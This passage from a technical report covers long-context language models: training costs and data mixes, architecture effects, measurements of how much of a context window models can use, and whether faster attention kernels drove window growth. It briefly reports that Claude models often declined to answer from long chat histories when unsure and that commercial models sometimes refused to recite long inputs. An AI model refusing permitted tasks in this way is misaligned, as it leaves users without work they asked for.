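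But most of the improvement in the average came from more training at the old length, which added 3.9 points, while the longer sequences added another 2.3. The longer sequences also took far more computation. In the full recipe, training on 20 billion tokens took 2,200 H100 GPU hours at the shorter length and 12,200 at the longer one. At those rates, 4 billion tokens would take about 440 hours at the shorter length and 2,440 at the longer one. The extra 2,000 hours would be enough to train on another 18 billion tokens at a length of 65,536, but nobody ran that comparison. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that longer sequences may not be the best use of computation. A faster kernel would make them more worthwhile by narrowing the gap in GPU hours.

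### Data and architecture can matter as much as length

Gao and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the sequence length at 65,536 tokens and the budget at 5 billion tokens. Long books and code repositories gave an average long-context score of 54.6, compared with 50.9 for long web pages. Changing only the short documents, which made up 40% of the data, gave scores from 52.0 to 54.6. These differences are about as large as the gain from training on sequences eight times as long, though the averages cover different sets of tasks.

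The best mix was 60% long documents and 40% short ones. Training only on long documents hurt long-context performance once the model had also learned to follow instructions, even though its perplexity on long books kept improving. The 2022 GPT-2 result is therefore weaker evidence of better long-context ability, because it was only about perplexity. Bertsch and colleagues similarly found that training loss during extension explained only 6% of the variation in HELMET scores.

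Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long documents from Llama 2's training data and filled the long sequences mainly with short ones. With inputs of up to 16,384 tokens, the model still made most of the gains over the original Llama 2. On NarrativeQA, it improved by 19.5%, compared with 18.2% when the long documents stayed in. Much of the early benefit may therefore come from adapting to new positions, which does not require texts with connections across their whole length.

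The share of long texts in long-context training data differs between recipes. It is about 25% in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) and 34% in both *Olmo 3* (2025) and the mixed-data experiments in *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026). One reason to limit the share is that training on long texts can weaken other abilities. In early tests for *Olmo 3*, a mix with 66% long data lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, and one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. The final 7-billion-parameter model used the 34% mix, and its maths score still fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during the long-context stage, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU stayed at 66.9. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a second long-context stage meant to restore maths, coding and reasoning.

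Architecture had the largest effect of all in the study by Bertsch and colleagues. With identical data and an identical extension, HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The differences came from choices that at least one well-known model family has made:

- **Normalisation.** Some models rescale queries and keys before multiplying them, which makes training more stable. Removing this step from the Olmo 3 architecture and normalising each layer's inputs instead of its outputs raised the score by 6 points.
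- **Sliding windows.** Limiting three-quarters of the layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens cost about 1 point in a model where every query head had its own keys and values.
- **Shared keys and values.** In models that already shared keys and values between query heads, the same sliding windows cost 9 points on average.

The last two choices shrink the KV cache, so a developer who adopts them to save memory on long contexts may also make the model worse at using those contexts. Even after 50 billion tokens of long-context training, the worst architecture scored lower than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion. The models were trained on far less text than commercial ones, but the difference persisted in two architectures that the team trained for longer.

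### How much of training uses the full length

Developers have not agreed on how much long-context training to use. *Olmo 3* lists budgets from under 20 billion tokens to 840 billion for models released up to late 2025. *Hunyuan-Large* describes about 10 billion tokens at a sequence length of 32,000 and another 10 billion at 256,000 as enough. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a much longer process, with six stages that raised the length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Meta's team increased the length only once the model had recovered its scores on short tasks and could find a planted fact anywhere in a text of the current length.

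The amount of training that seems sufficient depends on the test. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) proposed a recipe that uses only 5 billion tokens. When Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, the model found the planted fact every time but scored 23.1 on re-ranking search results, compared with 37.0 for Meta's own long-context version, Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues' final model, ProLong, outscored Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET with far fewer tokens. At a length of 128,000 tokens, ProLong averaged 49.4 after training on 40 billion tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.5 after about 800 billion.

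The amount of training at full length limits how much time a faster kernel can save. Suppose all 800 billion tokens in the long-context stage of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 came in sequences of 131,072 tokens. By the cost model, attention would account for about 7% of all operations in pre-training, and more than half of that would come from the main run at 8,192 tokens. Doubling the speed of attention would shorten pre-training by about 3.4%, including 1.5 percentage points from the long-context stage. For the 8-billion-parameter version, with the same number of tokens in each stage, it would shorten pre-training by about 9%.

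These are upper estimates, because the earlier stages used shorter sequences and Llama 3 uses a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. *Olmo 3* shows that such a mask can greatly reduce attention arithmetic. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6.05 trillion tokens, 50 billion of them in sequences of 65,536 tokens. Only about 13 billion of those, or 0.2% of all training tokens, came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. The rest came from shorter documents packed together, which need much less attention arithmetic when masked.

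A faster kernel matters much more to a team that only extends an existing model. ProLong's two stages took 14,400 GPU hours, 85% of them in the stage with sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* reports a smaller project, in which training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight A100s took 3 days at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens and 10 days at 80,000. The paper's proposed 5-billion-token extension would therefore take about 5 days at the longer length.

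## How well models use the context windows they have

From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold per year, according to Epoch AI. The input length at which the best models stayed accurate grew even faster, by more than 250-fold in nine months. Attention kernels sped up much less than either, so faster kernels can account for only part of the growth in windows and very little of the improvement in how models use them.

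### Measuring how much of a window a model can use

Epoch AI based the 30-fold estimate on a set of 123 models. It selected those whose context windows were among the ten longest at their release and fitted a constant growth rate to them. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 10- to 50-fold.

Epoch AI took scores from two benchmarks to measure how well models use their context windows. In Fiction.liveBench, models answer questions about stories of up to 192,000 tokens. In MRCR, which Kübler and colleagues also used, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must give the response to a particular one. Epoch AI used the easiest setting, which has two similar requests, the target and one distractor.

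For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length, then found the length at which the line crosses 80%. Suppose a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 85% at 10,000. It loses 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase, so its line reaches 80% at about 32,000 tokens. The published figure is the average for the two benchmarks. (If a model had a score on only one of them, Epoch AI estimated the other.)

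| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 | 88% |

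The size of a model's context window is a very poor guide to how much of it the model can use. Llama 4 Scout accepts 50 times as much text as o3, but o3 stays accurate on inputs about 270 times as long as Scout does.

The best models clearly improved, but the 250-fold figure is unreliable. Epoch AI's own estimate of the annual rate is 3,000-fold, with an interval from 200 to 20,000. One reason is that length is measured on a logarithmic scale, so moderate gains in accuracy become large gains in length. If accuracy falls by 10 points per tenfold increase in length, a model that gains 24 points at every length can handle inputs 250 times as long before falling below 80%. Another reason is that the scores begin in September 2024, so the first ten models scored counted as the top ten. Four of them fell below 80% before 500 tokens, so the starting point understates the best models of the time.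 From Gemini 1.5 Pro to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase was 128-fold.

The measure is also noisy. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same March 2025 version date, but one has an 80% length of 123,000 tokens and the other 14,000. The figure of 877,000 tokens relies partly on extrapolating the Fiction.liveBench line far beyond the benchmark's longest text. On MRCR's hardest setting, with seven distractors, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

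### Why accuracy falls on longer inputs

Longer inputs often come with harder questions, so a falling score does not prove that length is the problem. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes tests of 18 models that kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment:

- **Finding a planted sentence.** Accuracy fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. It also fell when the text contained distractors, such as the best writing advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate.
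- **Shuffled text.** All 18 models found the sentence more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma could not explain why.
- **Chat histories.** The models answered 306 questions about past conversations. They did much better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. Reasoning before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap.
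- **Copying.** The models had to copy one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere in the sequence. They made more errors as the sequence grew, though here the output grew along with the input.

The chat comparison is demanding because, in the short version, someone else has already done the search for the model. Some of the loss also occurred because Claude models often declined to answer from the full history when they were unsure.

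Accuracy drops more with longer prompts when a question requires outside knowledge. Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, describes a test by researchers at Adobe in which the text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on a short prompt to 70% on one of 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 88% to 30%.

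A model might fail any of these tests because it cannot find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and coding, and put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question in each. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than with short prompts.

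Du and colleagues then removed the other possible causes one at a time. They replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, which should barely distract a model, and accuracy still fell. They moved the evidence next to the question, with all the blank space in front, and Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. Finally, they masked the filler so the model attended only to the evidence and the question. The table shows accuracy in per cent with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

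| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The masked test is the most relevant to attention kernels. The model compared the same queries and keys as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. A sparse method that selected only the right tokens would leave them just as far apart, so neither a faster kernel nor better selection would have prevented the drop in performance. Du and colleagues suspect that training had biased the models towards certain positions. If so, the remedy is to change how the models are trained.

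The evidence is weaker for large commercial models. Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but some individual results were much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task and 1 point on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. Claude lost 68 points on general knowledge but only about 5 on coding, so something other than length may have caused the larger loss. Du and colleagues showed near-perfect retrieval only for the two small open models, because they did not measure recitation in the three commercial ones, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

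One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, shorter prompt that contains only the recited text. On school maths problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On one of RULER's question sets, it raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points. The method works only when the model can find the evidence.

### What newer models have overtaken

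The newest models in these studies date from mid-2025, and the best models released since then are far better at picking out the right passage. The next table shows scores on the second version of MRCR, with eight similar passages. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and CodingFleet collected the others.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
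|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In June 2025, the top model in Epoch AI's ranking scored above 80% on the eight-passage test only at 8,000 tokens. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 96.3% at about 100 times that length. Lee's November 2025 statement that leading models don't use their million-token windows effectively is therefore out of date for this kind of task.

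Open-weight models were well behind closed ones at the start of 2026. Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR* lists January scores of 89.7 for the closed Gemini 3 Pro, 55.5 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 and 44.2 for the open-weight Kimi-K2. Kubicek and colleagues' tests of Qwen-3.8-27B showed that newer open models can at least process much longer texts.

Tasks that require more than retrieval are still difficult. In GraphWalks, a model receives a long list of links in a network and must, for example, search outwards from a starting point. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on such searches at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chroma points out that longer inputs in this test also contain larger networks to search, so length is not the only reason for the drop.

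Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests how well models combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance staff do when they review a claim. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7%. GPT-6 Astra can find nearly any passage in a million tokens, but it fails most of the time when it has to combine information from many documents. The test has no version with short records, so its results don't separate failures caused by length from those caused by the difficulty of the work.

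### Did FlashAttention cause the growth in context windows?

Lee credits the growth from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024 to "clever algorithms like FlashAttention" and to massive data centres. The window grew 244-fold over that period, while attention became at most about 20 times as fast per GPU. FlashAttention was up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's attention, and FlashAttention-2 on an H100 was 2.7 times as fast as FlashAttention on an A100. A 20-fold speedup would extend a 4,096-token window to about 82,000 tokens if attention time per token stayed fixed, or to at most 18,000 if the total waiting time stayed fixed.

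The dates fit poorly too. The table sets the best speed of each kernel beside some of the longest windows of the time.

| Date | Kernel | Best speed (TFLOPs/s) | Context windows at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FlashAttention | about 125 | 4,096 |
| July 2023 | FlashAttention-2 | 230 | 100,000 (Claude 2) |
| Mid-2024 | FlashAttention-3 | 740 | 2 million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| 2026 | FlashAttention-4 | 1,613 | 1 million (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon) |

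Claude 2 came out in the same month as FlashAttention-2, too early to have depended on it. From mid-2023 to mid-2024, attention became 3.2 times as fast and the longest context window grew 20-fold. Attention speed then doubled, but the windows of leading models settled at a million tokens. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, with a window of 10 million tokens, but it could use hardly any of that window. Developers need months to train a model with a new kernel, so some delay between faster attention and longer windows is natural, but two years is a long delay.

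Google also built the first models with million-token windows. It trains Gemini on its own TPUs, which cannot run FlashAttention's GPU code. Rabe and Staats had already shown how to compute attention on a TPU without storing the score matrix.

Long context windows probably required some way to compute attention without storing the full score matrix, though not any particular kernel, because the matrix would not have fit in memory. On GPUs, FlashAttention made such long windows practical. Its later versions only sped up what developers could already do.

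Several other changes were at least as large:

- **Smaller caches.** DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction in cache size per token lets a server hold far more long conversations.
- **More hardware per sequence.** With methods such as Ring Attention, developers could fit longer sequences by adding chips.
- **Training.** Developers learned to extend a finished model's window with a new position encoding and a little more training.
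- **Spending.** An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 times as much computation per token at a million tokens as at 4,096, even with efficient attention. Developers chose to pay for this. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) shows that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. Most of those tokens were probably in short requests, but the figure gives an idea of how much more computation Google was willing to provide.

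These factors multiply one another, and nobody has measured how large context windows would have been without one of them, so the credit cannot be divided exactly among them. But a 20-fold speedup cannot account for 244-fold growth in window size unless developers also accepted much higher costs.

Kernels explain even less of the improvement in how models use their windows. OpenAI's score on the longest MRCR inputs rose from 36.6% to 96.3% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and both models accepted inputs of that length. Exact attention gives the same output however fast it runs, so the improvement must have come from the models themselves or from how long they reason before answering. (A faulty kernel can still lower the score, as the 8-bit case on Hopper GPUs did.)

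### Better use of context through longer reasoning

Efficient inference can improve long-context ability indirectly, through reasoning. Epoch AI's table lists some models twice, the second time with a label that apparently means an 8,000-token reasoning budget. Comparing the two entries shows the effect of reasoning when the model and window are the same.

| Model | 80% length without the label | 80% length with the label | Increase |
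|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,300 | 11,200 | 4.8× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,500 | 10,600 | 4.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,600 | 13,500 | 5.2× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18,400 | 141,900 | 7.7× |

Reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason at length, seems to have a similar effect. The 80% length was 4,900 tokens for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from its V3 model mainly by reinforcement learning, but only 175 tokens for an updated V3 from two months later. The figures are noisy, but all five comparisons show a difference in the same direction.

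In an essay on long-context inference, Epoch AI argues that cheaper long contexts would let models reason for longer before answering and let developers train them on tasks that take weeks. Success on such tasks is rare, so a model needs many long attempts to produce one it can learn from. Checking long answers and building practice tasks also take long chains of reasoning. Longer contexts might also let a model learn on the job by keeping its past work in context. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year, which is 35 times the context window of today's leading models.

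Models already write long chains of reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task in a set of benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same overall score with 27,000. According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon can write up to a million tokens in one response, compared with 128,000 for GPT-6 Astra and 64,000 for the previous Gemini.

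But a model writes these tokens one at a time, which is when a better attention kernel helps least. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B writes 128,000 tokens on one H100, starting from a short prompt. According to Kübler and colleagues' timing formula, this would take about 20 minutes, including 6 minutes to read the key-value cache. A perfect kernel would save 36 seconds, while storing the cache in 8 bits would save about two and a half minutes.

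Kernels help more when the developer trains on the finished answer, because the model then processes the whole sequence at once. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 62,000-token answer, attention accounts for about half the arithmetic, so doubling the speed of attention would shorten that training step by about a quarter.

Ever-longer contexts may not be the best way to handle long tasks. Epoch AI itself mentions a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, and some lose track and waste large sums well before their context windows are full. Written records may also leave out much of what a person learns from experience.

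Developers have found ways to handle long tasks without a longer window. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its window fills up and search the earlier text when needed, whereas older models had to compress everything into a summary. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, which has a window of a million tokens, stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. This resembles the remedy of Du and colleagues, since the model selects what it needs and continues with a shorter input. An agent that works this way processes many moderately long inputs instead of one very long one, so attention takes up less of its computing time and a faster kernel saves less time.
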